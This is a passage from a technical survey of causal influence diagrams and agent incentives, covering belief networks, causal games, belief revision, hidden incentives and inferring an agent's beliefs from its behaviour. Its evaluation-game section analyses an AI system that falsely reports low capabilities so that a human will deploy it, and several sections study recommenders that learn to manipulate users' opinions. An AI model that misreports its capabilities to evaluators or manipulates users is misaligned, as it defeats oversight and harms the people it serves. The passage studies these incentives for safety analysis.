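An agent's environment often contains other agents whose behaviour depends on what they believe. To represent beliefs, Everitt and colleagues point to networks of influence diagrams. Gal and Pfeffer (2014), in *Networks of Influence Diagrams*, build such a network from blocks. Each block is an influence diagram with one or more agents and represents one mental model of the situation. The top block often represents reality. Special chance nodes in a block give the probability one agent assigns to another agent using a particular block to make a decision.

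Gal and Pfeffer illustrate this with a baseball game. Alice manages the batting team and can tell a runner to steal a base. Bob manages the other team and can call a pitch-out, a pitch that makes it easier to catch a runner who is stealing but hurts his team if nobody runs. In the top block, the runner is slow, and both managers know it. But Bob thinks Alice probably believes the runner is fast. The network represents this with a second block, identical except that the runner is fast, and Bob assigns a probability of 0.8 to Alice using that block.

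With the payoffs in the example and Alice's team ahead, Alice would always tell the runner to steal if she thought he was fast. Bob therefore expects a payoff of 18.8 if he calls a pitch-out and 3.2 if he does not, so he should call it. But Alice knows the runner is slow and keeps him where he is, so the unnecessary pitch-out reduces Bob's payoff by 10. (Gal and Pfeffer report that Bob does not call one, but this does not follow from their payoffs.) Bob makes the wrong choice because he is wrong about what Alice believes, even though he is right about the runner, the rules and the payoffs.

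The formalism also distinguishes an agent's best response, given its beliefs in a block, from what it actually does there. The two can differ because the agent may use another block to make the decision. In one example, a toothpaste company knows that an advertisement would raise the chance of high sales from 0.5 to 0.7. It also knows that once it had paid for the advertisement, its executives would believe the chance was 0.9 and might produce too much. The arrow from advertising to sales is real, but the executives would overestimate its strength. In Gal and Pfeffer's solution, the company decides not to advertise, although it would have if it could have trusted its later judgement.

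The payoffs they give do not produce this result either, because even at the true probability of 0.7, increasing production after an advertisement has an expected value of 28, against 23 for keeping production as it is. But the reasoning works if low sales after an advertisement and an increase in production cost the company 120 instead of 70. Increasing production is then worth 13, while not advertising is worth 15, so a company that expected to overproduce would do better not to advertise.

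Gal and Pfeffer also tested the approach on repeated rock-paper-scissors. Their program used several models of its opponent, including ones in which the opponent was trying to outguess it. It beat ten leading programs from an earlier competition in matches of 3,000 rounds, though Gal and Pfeffer had disabled the competition winner's fallback to random play when it was losing. The result shows that modelling an opponent's reasoning can help in a simple game where each round quickly shows whether a prediction was right.

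### Games with an uncertain causal structure

Economists usually represent uncertainty about other parties with a *Bayesian game*, in which each player has a "type" that contains everything the player privately knows or believes. Networks of influence diagrams can represent the same situations, but Gal and Pfeffer argue that types hide an important distinction. If two types of player rank the same actions differently, the Bayesian game may not show whether they want different things or believe different things about the world. For example, one recommender might show political posts because it values heated opinions for their own sake, and another because it thinks they lead to clicks. Correcting a false belief about clicks could change the behaviour of the second but not of the first.

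Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues extend their formula to a *causal Bayesian game*, in which several players do not know the true causal model and the game specifies each player's credences over the possible ones. In a *causal Nash equilibrium*, each player's action maximises expected utility under that player's credences, given what the others do. *Choosing with unknown causal information* (2019) uses the same kind of game to show that standard ideas from game theory carry over to players who reason causally.

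Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, add beliefs about the other players' beliefs. In their example, an attacker decides whether to attack, and a defender decides whether to carry out a threat to retaliate. The attacker cannot see how capable the defender is of retaliating. The defender does not know this and gives equal probability to two causal structures, one in which that capability affects the attacker's decision and one in which it does not.

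The players in such a game can disagree about how probable each causal structure is, but they must agree on which structures are possible, so the game still leaves out any link that nobody has thought of. Vonk and colleagues add that finding equilibria across several structures may be too complex for practical use.

### The evaluation game

Standard Bayesian games also assume a *common prior*. The players start with the same probabilities for the possible situations, and their beliefs differ only because they have since observed different things. An AI system and the person testing it may not start with the same probabilities, so Foxabbott and colleagues drop this assumption in their *incomplete-information influence diagrams*. These consist of a set of models, including the actual one. Each model contains an ordinary diagram and, for each agent, a probability distribution over the whole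 set. Because the models refer to one another, a small set can represent beliefs about beliefs to any depth.

Foxabbott and colleagues say that networks of influence diagrams assume a common prior, but Gal and Pfeffer say that their networks don't need one. The baseball example seems to support Gal and Pfeffer, since Bob is certain that the runner is slow but believes that Alice is certain the runner is fast.

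The main example of Foxabbott and colleagues is the honesty test described earlier, which the AI system mistakes for a test of dangerous capabilities. The system has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities otherwise, and it reports either "high" or "low". It gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 if not, and the human gets 0 for not deploying it. The human's model is correct, and the system's model differs from it in two ways:

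| | Human's model | AI system's model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the human sees | The capabilities and the report | Only the report |
| What the human gets for deploying the system | 1 if the report is honest, −5 if not | 1 if capabilities are low, −5 if high |
| An equilibrium | The system reports honestly, and the human deploys it if the report is honest | The system always reports "low", and the human deploys it if it reports "low" |

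In a *Nash equilibrium*, each party's policy is a best response to the other's. In the honest equilibrium of the human's model, the human deploys the system every time, and both get a payoff of 1.

In the system's model, the human cannot check the report. If the system always reports "low", the report carries no information, and the human deploys the system because the expected value of doing so is positive: 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4. (The value would be negative if more than one system in six had high capabilities.) The system expects the human to reject a report of "high", so it has no reason to make one.

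Each party now follows the policy from its own model. The system always reports "low", and the human deploys it only if the report is honest. When capabilities are low, the report is true and the human deploys the system. When they are high, the human sees that the report is false and does not deploy it. The system expected a payoff of 1, but on average it gets 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the human gets 0.9.

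This pair of policies is not an equilibrium in the human's model, because the system could raise its payoff from 0.8 to 1 by being honest. It is not an equilibrium in the system's model either, because there the human sees only the report and so cannot follow a rule that compares it with the capabilities. If the report were always "low", that human would do best to deploy the system every time. The two policies come from different equilibria, so an analyst who solved either model alone would not predict the pair.

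The example also shows why assuming a common prior is too restrictive. The system would be certain of its own model whichever model was correct. If it had reached that certainty by updating a common prior on what it observed, the prior must have given the human's model zero probability. But the human is certain of that model, and it is correct.

### Predicting behaviour without a shared model

Foxabbott and colleagues prove that a Nash equilibrium exists in their combined framework if the sets of models and actions are finite and no agent forgets what it knew or did. But they argue that this kind of equilibrium is a poor guide to behaviour. The human's policy must specify what the human would do in both models, including the one only the system believes in. The human is certain that this model is false, so nothing done in it affects the human's expected payoff. An equilibrium therefore allows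 the human to do anything there, such as deciding at random.

However, the system thinks that the human believes in that model, and it has no reason to expect a rational human who believes in it to decide at random. The equilibrium concept is also too permissive. If the human's policy for the imagined model were to deploy only systems that report "high", the system's best response would be to report "high" every time, and this would also count as an equilibrium.

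The proposed alternative is to work upwards through a limited number of levels of belief, starting with one party's behaviour taken as given. Suppose the AI system thinks the human expects honest reports. It then predicts the human will deploy it if it reports "low", so it always reports "low". The actual human foresees this, compares the report with the real capabilities, and deploys the system only if they match. This gives the behaviour described above, and at every level each party acts rationally given its beliefs.

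The prediction depends on the assumption at the lowest level. If the system thought that the human expected it to report the opposite of the truth, it would predict that the human would deploy only systems that reported "high". It would then report "high" every time, and the actual human would deploy it only when its capabilities were high. The system's average payoff would be 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. That assumption is far-fetched, but it doesn't change the payoffs or either model of the test. To predict the system's reports, an evaluator would therefore need to know both what the system believes about the test and what it thinks the human expects.

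## Whether experience and training reveal a missing link

So far, the agent's beliefs have stayed fixed while it acted on them. In practice, an agent sees some of the results of its actions and may revise its beliefs when a result surprises it. Training can also lead an agent to exploit a link without giving it any belief about that link.

### Revising beliefs about causes

In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø model an agent that acts repeatedly in a world whose causal model never changes. The random inputs take new values in each period, and the agent knows their distribution. An action consists of an intervention and a list of variables whose resulting values the agent will see. After an observation *o*, the agent's credence in a causal model *g* becomes

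P(*g* | *o*) = P(*g*) × P(*o* | *g*) / Σ P(*h*) × P(*o* | *h*)

where P(*o* | *g*) is the probability that *g* would produce that observation after the intervention, and the sum runs over all the models *h* that the agent considers possible.

This formula divides by zero if the agent observes something that all those models rule out. Halpern and colleagues therefore give the agent a *conditional probability system*, which includes fallback credences for every such case. The agent ignores these fallback credences when it plans, because it does not expect to need them.

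The agent values an action for its immediate expected utility and for the information it provides, which may improve later choices, so it can have a reason to experiment. In a *steady state*, the agent's action has the highest value given its beliefs, and no result the action can have in the true model would change those beliefs. The agent then repeats the action forever, even if its beliefs are false.

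### The cobra bounty and the dawn ritual

Halpern and colleagues illustrate a belief that corrects itself with the story of a governor in British India who paid a bounty for dead cobras. Some residents began breeding cobras to collect it, and many of the snakes escaped. In the true model,

snakes = 1 − hunting + 2 × breeding

utility = −2 × snakes − bounty × hunting

where hunting and breeding are both 1 if there is a bounty and 0 if there is not. The governor's model leaves out breeding. He therefore expects the bounty to reduce the snake population from 1 to 0, for a utility of −1, compared with −2 if he does nothing. Instead the population rises to 2 and his utility is −5. His model had ruled this out, so he abandons it, adopts the true model and withdraws the bounty.

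The result shows the governor that his model is wrong, but not what is missing from it. He sees the snakes and the hunting but not the breeding, so he could also conclude that hunting drives snakes into the city. He reaches the truth only because Halpern and colleagues make the true model his fallback belief. If he believed the other explanation, he would still withdraw the bounty, but he would also refuse to send soldiers to hunt cobras, even though that might have worked.

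In the second example, a fictional tribe performs a ritual before every dawn because its members believe that the sun would not rise otherwise. In their model, performing the ritual leads to a utility of 9 and skipping it leads to a utility of 0. The sun rises each time, so they keep their belief. Skipping the ritual once would refute it, but they are certain they are right and see no point in testing it.

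A recommender can get stuck in the same way. Suppose that opinions do not affect clicks on apolitical posts, and that the earlier recommender believes 60% of users are heated whatever it shows them. It shows political posts, which do heat 60% of users, so what it observes matches its belief. To discover that its posts are the cause, it would have to show apolitical posts and then check users' opinions.

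### Settling down, and failing to

Halpern and colleagues prove that an agent always reaches a steady state if its environment is deterministic, meaning that the random inputs always take the same values. The result also requires that the set of possible models is finite, that the agent breaks ties between equally good actions consistently, and that its conditional probability system covers the true model, even if the agent at first gives that model a credence of zero. Without randomness, an observation changes the agent's beliefs only by eliminating at least one model. Since there are finitely many models, the beliefs eventually stop changing.

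This guarantees that the agent's beliefs settle, but not that they are true. The tribe is in a steady state from the first morning.

When outcomes are random, an agent may never settle on one action. In the third example, an agent chooses between left and right, each of which pays 1 or nothing. It considers two models. In one, right pays with probability 0.75 and left with probability 0.5, and in the other these probabilities are swapped. In fact, both actions pay with probability 0.5. If the agent keeps choosing right, it wins only half the time, as the model favouring left predicts. Each win multiplies the odds of that model by 0.5/0.75 and each loss by 0.5/0.25, so one win and one loss together raise the odds by a third. The agent eventually switches to left, but left also wins only half the time, so the agent later switches back and continues to alternate forever. It never rules out either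 model, because any sequence of wins and losses is possible under both.

The same problem affects a recommender that is certain of a link that does not exist. It expects 0.64 clicks per political post and gets 0.4, but its model allows for any single post to be ignored, so no result forces it to give up the model. If it were only 99% sure, each click would multiply the odds of the link by 0.64/0.4 and each ignored post would multiply them by 0.36/0.6. After about 40 posts, its credence would typically fall below 0.42, where it switches to apolitical posts. Those get 0.5 clicks per post whether or not the link exists, so a recommender that sees only clicks would learn nothing more about the link.

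Suppose the link is real but the recommender's credence in it is only 0.3. It expects 0.472 clicks from a political post, which is 0.028 fewer than it would otherwise expect. If the link exists, the recommender could gain 0.14 clicks on every later post. It will therefore test the link by trying a political post if it gives later clicks enough weight, but not if it values only the next click. If its credence is zero, it has no reason to run the test, however much weight it gives later clicks.

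### Agents that suspect they have missed something

An agent may suspect that its models are incomplete without knowing what they lack. Halpern and colleagues represent this with two guesses. One is the probability *s* that an action will lead to a surprise that none of the agent's models can explain. The other is the value *v* of the agent's prospects after such a surprise. The value of the action is then

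*s* × *v* + (1 − *s*) × (its value according to the known models)

where the known part also allows for surprises later on. A steady state now requires that the agent's estimates of *s* stay the same as well.

Suppose the tribe values each day at 0.9 times the day before. In the tribe's model, performing the ritual forever is then worth 9 / (1 − 0.9) = 90, and skipping it once is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81. Suppose the members also think there is a 10% chance that skipping it will lead to a surprise worth *v*, and that they would otherwise go back to the ritual for good. A test is then worthwhile only if 0.1*v* + 0.9 × 81 > 90, which requires *v* to be more than 171, almost twice the value of their current life. Halpern and colleagues likewise note that possible surprises attract an agent only when its known options are poor. A recommender that already gets plenty of clicks would therefore have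 little reason to look for links missing from its model.

### What an agent must know to do well after changes

These examples concern agents in a single unchanging environment. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that agents that do well across many changed versions of an environment must have learned its causal structure.

The changes they consider are *local interventions*, which replace a variable's value by a fixed rule that ignores all other variables. Such a rule might set the variable to a constant, add 1 to it or reverse it. They also allow *mixtures*, which apply different local interventions with given probabilities. The agent knows which change has occurred but cannot retrain. The theorem has two main conditions:

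- The agent's decision does not affect its utility through any other variable.
- The best policy depends on how the variables in the environment are distributed.

Under these conditions, the agent's optimal policies for all the mixtures determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect utility. This holds for "almost all" diagrams, except those whose probabilities and utilities happen to balance exactly. If the agent's expected utility is always within a small amount *δ* of the best possible, its policies determine an approximate model. That model may lack some weak links, and the errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to *δ*. Conversely, Richens and Everitt prove that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies that are nearly optimal after such changes.

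The proof relies on finding the points at which the agent switches decisions. *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) gives a simple example. An agent earns 1 for correctly guessing whether a variable *A* is 0 or 1. When *B* is 0, *A* is 0 with probability 0.7, so the agent guesses 0. Suppose someone sets *B* to 0 with probability *q* and otherwise sets *A* to 1. The probability that *A* is 0 is then 0.7*q*, so an optimal agent switches its guess when *q* falls below 5/7. An observer who sees the switch at 5/7 can calculate the probability of 0.7 from it. The same procedure with *B* set to 1 gives a probability of 0.1. Since the two probabilities differ, the observer can conclude that *B* affects *A*.

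### Whether this covers the agent's own influence

The first condition excludes every variable on a path from the decision to utility. By the path test, an instrumental control incentive is possible on exactly these variables. The theorem could therefore show that a robust click predictor has learned how the news affects opinions, but not that a recommender has learned how its own posts affect them. Richens and Everitt say the condition mainly simplifies the proofs, so they expect the result to extend to such cases. Ceriscioli (2026), in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, says the condition restricts the result to "a very limited set of decision tasks".

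Ceriscioli and Mohan drop this condition. Their algorithm recovers the causal graph from an agent's optimal policies even when its decision affects utility through other variables. But the algorithm's input must include which variables the decision directly affects, and with what probabilities. In their example, the decision affects *B*, *B* affects *A*, and *A* affects utility. The algorithm recovers the link from *B* to *A*, but its input must already include the link from the decision to *B*, which for a recommender is the link from posts to opinions.

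Some assumption of this kind is necessary. The recommender that believes 60% of users are heated whatever it shows them is wrong about the link. Suppose someone makes all users calm after they see a post, makes them all heated, reverses their opinions, or does each of these with some probability. The recommender still makes the best choice, because it predicts clicks on both kinds of post correctly. It is right about opinions after political posts, and opinions do not affect clicks on apolitical ones.

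This can also hold when opinions affect apolitical clicks. If heated users clicked apolitical posts with probability 0.3, a recommender that modelled 40% of users as heated regardless would make the same choices as a fully informed one after every such change. Its click predictions would be wrong, but it would correctly predict the difference in click probability between the two posts, and its choice depends only on that difference.

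Their later conference paper, *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025), states without this qualification that agents that can adapt to such changes must have learned the causal model, even when their actions affect the environment. Ceriscioli adds that how much of the model one can recover depends on the causal knowledge one assumes at the start. The recommender example is a reason to read the general claim with that dependence in mind.

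### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, take a different approach that does cover an agent's influence on its environment. They vary the agent's goals and keep the environment the same. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can observe the current state and can get from any state to any other. Each action's probabilities of leading from one state to another stay fixed. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance.

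For *n* above 1, the agent's policy then determines an estimate of the probability *P* that a given action leads from one given state to another. The error of the estimate is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

Richens and colleagues obtain this estimate by offering the agent choices between incompatible goals. For example, a recommender could be asked to choose between heating a user's opinion at least 60 times in 100 attempts and heating it fewer than 60 times. Its first action would show which goal it treated as more likely to succeed. Repeating the choice with different thresholds would give an estimate of how often its posts heat opinions.

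If political posts heat opinions with probability 0.6 and *δ* is 0.1, the error is at most 0.23 for goals with 11 sub-goals and 0.07 for goals with 101. The guarantee is weaker for rare effects. If an effect has probability 0.01, the bound with 101 sub-goals is about 0.015, so the agent could miss the effect entirely.

Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests an agent can contain an accurate model without being competent at everything, at least in a small environment.

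Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals concern only the next state can be optimal without having learned anything about these probabilities. The main theorem therefore applies to agents with long-term goals. A recommender that only has to get the next click is close to the next-state case, so it may learn nothing about these probabilities.

The result also assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment, whereas a recommender usually has to guess what its users think. It shows only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. The agent may also know what changes follow its action without knowing which caused which. Suppose a political post leads to a heated opinion and a click in the same time step. A general agent must know that both follow, but it need not know whether the opinion caused the click, and a path through opinion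 to clicks exists only if it did.

### Plans that rely on the agent's ignorance

A plan that relies on a recommender not having learned that it can manipulate its users is likely to fail as the recommender becomes more capable. The steady-state model shows that such ignorance can last, but it lasts most easily when the agent has few goals, looks only one step ahead and assigns the link zero probability. A patient agent has a reason to test a link it considers unlikely but possible, and an agent that can achieve many long-term goals must have learned the main effects of its actions on the states it sees.

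Designers also cannot assume that a capable agent knows about a particular link, so a safe design has to work whether or not it does. The theorems apply only to agents that perform well over a very large set of changes or goals, and no one can test a deployed system on all of them. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that an agent can be right about all the effects of its decisions in training and still hold any of several beliefs about a changed environment.

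### Learning to influence without knowing it

An agent can also learn to exploit a link that it does not represent. Suppose a recommender keeps only two numbers, the average clicks on political posts and the average clicks on apolitical ones. It tries both for a while, finds averages of 0.64 and 0.5, and settles on political posts. Political posts make users' opinions more heated, and heated users click more, so training favors these posts even though the recommender has no variable for opinions. It ends up behaving exactly like a recommender that models both effects.

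A recommender with a false causal model can keep underestimating how many clicks political posts get, but one that learns directly from clicks will not do so for long. If the designers removed the link by keeping all users calm, the recommender that learns from clicks would keep showing political posts until its click averages reflected the change.

Keeping averages is enough here because the post affects opinion before the user decides whether to click it. If a post made users more likely to click later posts, an algorithm that credited each post only with its own click would not normally detect the benefit. Designers might therefore try to prevent manipulation by training a system only on immediate results, but whether this works depends on the rest of the training process.

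### Hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this question in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. *Auto-induced distributional shift* occurs when a learner's outputs change its future inputs. The learner has an incentive to cause this shift if doing so would improve its performance. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive *hidden* if the learner would not learn to act on it more often than by chance, even with unlimited capacity and training, and *revealed* otherwise.

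The experiments compared ordinary training with *population-based training*, which trains several learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20% and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each learner's ordinary algorithm still optimises only immediate results, but selection between learners can favour those whose earlier actions improved their later results.

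In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero. Its squared error on each step is lowest on average if it predicts zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero on the next step. Predicting above 0.5 adds at least 0.25 to the current step's average error but removes the other number's variance from the next step's error. A learner fails the test if it makes this trade.

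The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action. Its reward is:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per round, and one that always defects gets −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the agent to maximize only the current reward, so it should defect. It fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects.

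With ordinary training, the standard learners in both tests almost always passed. With population-based training, they often failed, especially in large populations with frequent selection. The reward and the immediate objective were the same in both cases, so the change in training revealed the incentive.

Selection over longer periods explains only part of this, because agents failed even when selection took place after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also favors cooperation because an agent's actions are correlated across steps. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it tends to be receiving the benefit. To separate the two explanations, they replaced population-based training with an outer algorithm that adjusts the learner to increase total reward over each interval. Agents then cooperated only if the interval was longer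 than one step, as the first explanation predicts.

They tested the correlation with Q-learning, a standard method for estimating the value of each action from experience. They used no outer algorithm and gave future rewards no weight. In three of five runs, the agent still cooperated about 80–90% of the time. If its previous action were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating would earn −0.5. But the agent usually repeats its last action, so it mostly receives 0 for cooperating twice in a row or −0.5 for defecting twice in a row. These outcomes can bring its value estimates for the two actions close together and keep it cooperating.

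This resembles Cheryl's mistake about bananas. The agent's current action is evidence of its previous one, and the learning method credits the current action with the previous one's effect. The agent ends up investing in its own future reward, even though its objective gives that reward no weight and it has no model of how its actions affect that reward.

### Moving learners between environments

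Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called *context swapping*. It moves the learners between copies of the environment, so that when one learner makes the next step easier, another learner benefits. In both tests, this reduced failures almost to the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, in which agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

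The remedy did not work well in a simulated news recommender. Showing an article increased the user's interest in its topic, and how often users came back depended on how much the top article interested them. A simple neural network learned to predict which article a user would click. Krueger and colleagues ran it 20 times with population-based training and 20 times without, using 20 learners and selecting every ten steps.

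Population-based training made the predictions more accurate sooner. It also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. In most runs, a single type of user made up almost the whole audience after a few hundred steps. At accuracies above 60%, recommenders trained this way had caused more change than equally accurate ones trained without it, though at low accuracies they had caused less.

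The simulation is weaker evidence than the two simple tests. Krueger and colleagues built the influence on users into the simulation, so the recommenders changed their users under either kind of training. The pattern of results also held only if the types of user were about equally common at first and the mix of users changed faster than their interests. Comparing recommenders of equal accuracy helps rule out the explanation that population-based training just learns faster. But accuracy partly results from the influence, because a more uniform audience is easier to predict.

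Later theory helps explain why training on immediate results can hide an incentive. Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 that even an optimal agent with one-step goals need not learn how its actions change its environment. But the Q-learning result shows that an agent can exploit such a change without that knowledge, and the selection results show that a process outside the agent can find the change for it. For example, a company that trains its recommenders on single clicks but keeps whichever version has the best monthly figures is also selecting for influence on users.

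## What an observer can learn about the links an agent believes in

A designer who wants to predict an agent's incentives needs to know which causal links the agent believes in, but often sees only what the agent does. Bellot and colleagues work out how much the designer can infer from that behaviour. They assume the agent acts on a subjective model, which they call its *internal model*. This model has to fit the agent's decisions, but nothing inside the agent needs to resemble it.

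They also assume that the agent is *grounded* in the environment where the observer watched it. This means that for each decision available there, the agent's internal model assigns every combination of outcomes its true probability. Reinforcement learning could plausibly produce such an agent. The observer knows these probabilities and the agent's utility, so it can predict what the agent will do as long as nothing changes.

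After a change, an agent is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision because another decision is better in every internal model that fits the observations. It is *strongly predictable* if only one decision remains.

### Two models behind the same behaviour

Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with an AI system that chooses between treatments 0 and 1 and tries to get as many patients as possible to recover. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, which has two levels. Whichever treatment they get, 40% of patients have blood pressure at level 1. All of them recover with treatment 1, and half with treatment 0. A third of the remaining patients recover with either treatment.

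Now suppose the system has to treat people who also take a second drug, which fixes blood pressure at level 1. The drug changes nothing for the 40% who would have had that level anyway. But nobody has seen how the other 60% do at level 1, so a grounded system could believe anything about them. Two internal models, here called A and B, fit the observations exactly and lead to opposite choices:

| Recovery rate | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
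| --- | --- | --- |
| Observed, without the second drug | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Expected with the second drug, model A | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Expected with the second drug, model B | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Range over all models that fit | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 1 |

The bottom of each range includes only the patients already at level 1 who recover, while the top also includes everyone whose blood pressure the drug changes. The system's preference for treatment 1 is the expected recovery rate with treatment 1 minus the rate with treatment 0, so it can be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. Its preference for treatment 0 can be as low as 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Since both bounds are negative, the observer cannot rule out either treatment. The observer still learns something, because without the observations both bounds would be −1.

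The theorem generalises this comparison of worst and best cases. Let *z* be the value that the change imposes. If the agent observes nothing before it decides and its utility is either 0 or 1, the observer can rule out decision *b* if and only if some other decision *a* satisfies

P(*z* and success | do(*a*)) > P(*z* and success | do(*b*)) + 1 − P(*z* | do(*b*))

The left side is the worst case for *a*, and the right side is the best case for *b*. Suppose the recovery rates at level 1 were the same but a share *p* of patients already had that level. The observer could then rule out treatment 0 if *p* > 0.5*p* + 1 − *p*, or *p* > 2/3. It is easier to predict what happens in a changed environment if its conditions were already common in the old one.

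The same reasoning applies to the recommender. With the base numbers, 40% of users who see a political post stay calm, and 40% of those click. If the designers found a way to keep every user calm, the observations would be consistent with political posts getting anything from 0.16 to 0.76 clicks, while apolitical posts would still get 0.5. A recommender that believes heated opinions cause the extra clicks expects 0.4 from political posts and will drop them. One that believes heated users click more only because they are the ones who like political posts expects 0.64 and will keep showing them. Both recommenders are grounded, and they behaved identically before the change.

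### What loosens and tightens the bounds

Several of these assumptions are unrealistic, so Bellot and colleagues recalculate the bounds for the medical system under weaker ones:

| Assumption | Lowest preference for treatment 1 | Lowest preference for treatment 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system is grounded and aims at recovery | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Its probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
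| It aims at its own proxy, which is positive in at least 90% of recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Level 1 becomes more common, at 90% of patients, for unknown reasons | −0.56 | −1 |
| Blood pressure changes in an unknown way | −1 | −1 |

The second row comes from sampling probability distributions close to the true one, which can miss the worst case, so the real bounds may be slightly lower. The fourth row is a cautious estimate, and the system may be more predictable than it shows. In the last row, the agent knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, and the observer can never rule out a decision, whatever the observations are. If the agent chooses only approximately the best option, the observer needs a wider margin between two decisions before ruling one out.

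Watching the agent in more environments helps, provided the agent is grounded in those too. Knowing something about the structure of its internal model also helps. Suppose the observer knew that, in the agent's model, nothing hidden affects both blood pressure and recovery. The recovery rates at level 1 would then apply to everyone who takes the second drug. The agent would expect all patients to recover with treatment 1 and half to recover with treatment 0, so the observer could predict its choice with certainty. But this assumes the observer already knows some of what the agent believes, which is what the observer was trying to find out.

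### Fairness and harm in the agent's own model

Bellot and colleagues write in their introduction that an observer provably cannot infer from behaviour alone whether an agent considers its decisions fair or harmful. Their results support this claim for fairness but only partly for harm.

A decision counts as fair to a person if, in the agent's model, the expected utility would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. Suppose a decision has an average utility of 0.7 for one group. The observations don't constrain what the average would have been had the same people belonged to another group, so it could be anything from 0 to 1. Switching groups could therefore change the average utility by anything from −0.7 to 0.3. This range always has a width of 1 and includes zero, so the observer can never conclude that the agent thinks it is being unfair, or that it thinks it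 is close to being fair.

A treatment harms a patient, in the sense used here, if the patient does not recover but would have recovered with the other treatment. In the medical example, 60% of patients recover with treatment 1 and 40% with treatment 0. In any model that fits these figures, at least 20% of patients would recover with treatment 1 but not with treatment 0, and at most 60% would. The observer can therefore conclude that the system believes treatment 0 would harm at least one patient in five. (The formula that Bellot and colleagues print gives a range of 0 to 40%, but that is the range for the share of patients who would recover with both treatments.)

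### Changing how the world works

An observer who can run experiments can learn more. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. For example, a firm that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

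In one example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, so it chooses right. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has time to learn this, the mouse chooses left. It also chooses left if the ice gets so slippery that it usually ends up on the wrong side.

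A *mechanised causal graph* records these responses. For each ordinary variable, it adds a *mechanism variable* that specifies how the ordinary variable depends on its direct causes. The mouse's policy is the mechanism of its decision. An arrow runs from one mechanism to another if changing the first while holding the rest fixed changes the second. In the example, arrows run to the policy from the slipperiness of the ice and the location of the cheese.

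A further experiment distinguishes an agent's goals from its means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops responding to how slippery the ice is, which shows that its position was only a means. Kenton and colleagues prove that such experiments recover the correct influence diagram under several conditions. The most demanding are that agents respond optimally to every change and that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way.

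This method shows a limitation of the path test. In the earlier example, rewarding the recommender for clicks predicted from users' original opinions removed the path through their later opinions. But designers usually build such a predictor from data on past users. If those users had reacted differently to posts, the predictor would be different, and so would the policy trained on it. The system therefore adapts to how posts influence people, even though the ordinary diagram shows no incentive to influence them. Kenton and colleagues conclude that one can trust the path test only if no mechanism other than a policy depends on other mechanisms.

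### Whether adapting reveals a belief

It is less clear whether these experiments reveal what an agent believed beforehand. The agent has to know about a change before it can adapt to it, so it may learn the link being tested from the experiment itself. If the agent learns by retraining, the result describes the training process more than the trained system. Kenton and colleagues accept this. They count a thermostat as an agent only together with its designers, and they generally don't count a policy that no longer learns as an agent unless its training is included. Even the recommender that kept only average clicks would adapt in time, without any belief about opinions.

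A better test of whether an agent believes in a link would be to tell it that the link has disappeared and see whether its behavior changes. Take two recommenders that both show political posts. One believes that the posts heat 60% of users, and the other believes that 60% are heated whatever it shows them. If both learn that posts no longer affect opinions, the first now expects 0.4 clicks from political posts and switches to apolitical ones. The second already believed that posts had no effect, so it keeps showing political ones.

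Ryan Carey raised a more basic objection in the comments on the post *Discovering Agents* (zac_kenton, 2022). The method needs someone to divide the variables into ordinary ones and mechanisms, but a physical system does not come with that division. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and how accurate an ant's belief about a coming fight has to be before it counts as a representation of the ant's influence. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers.

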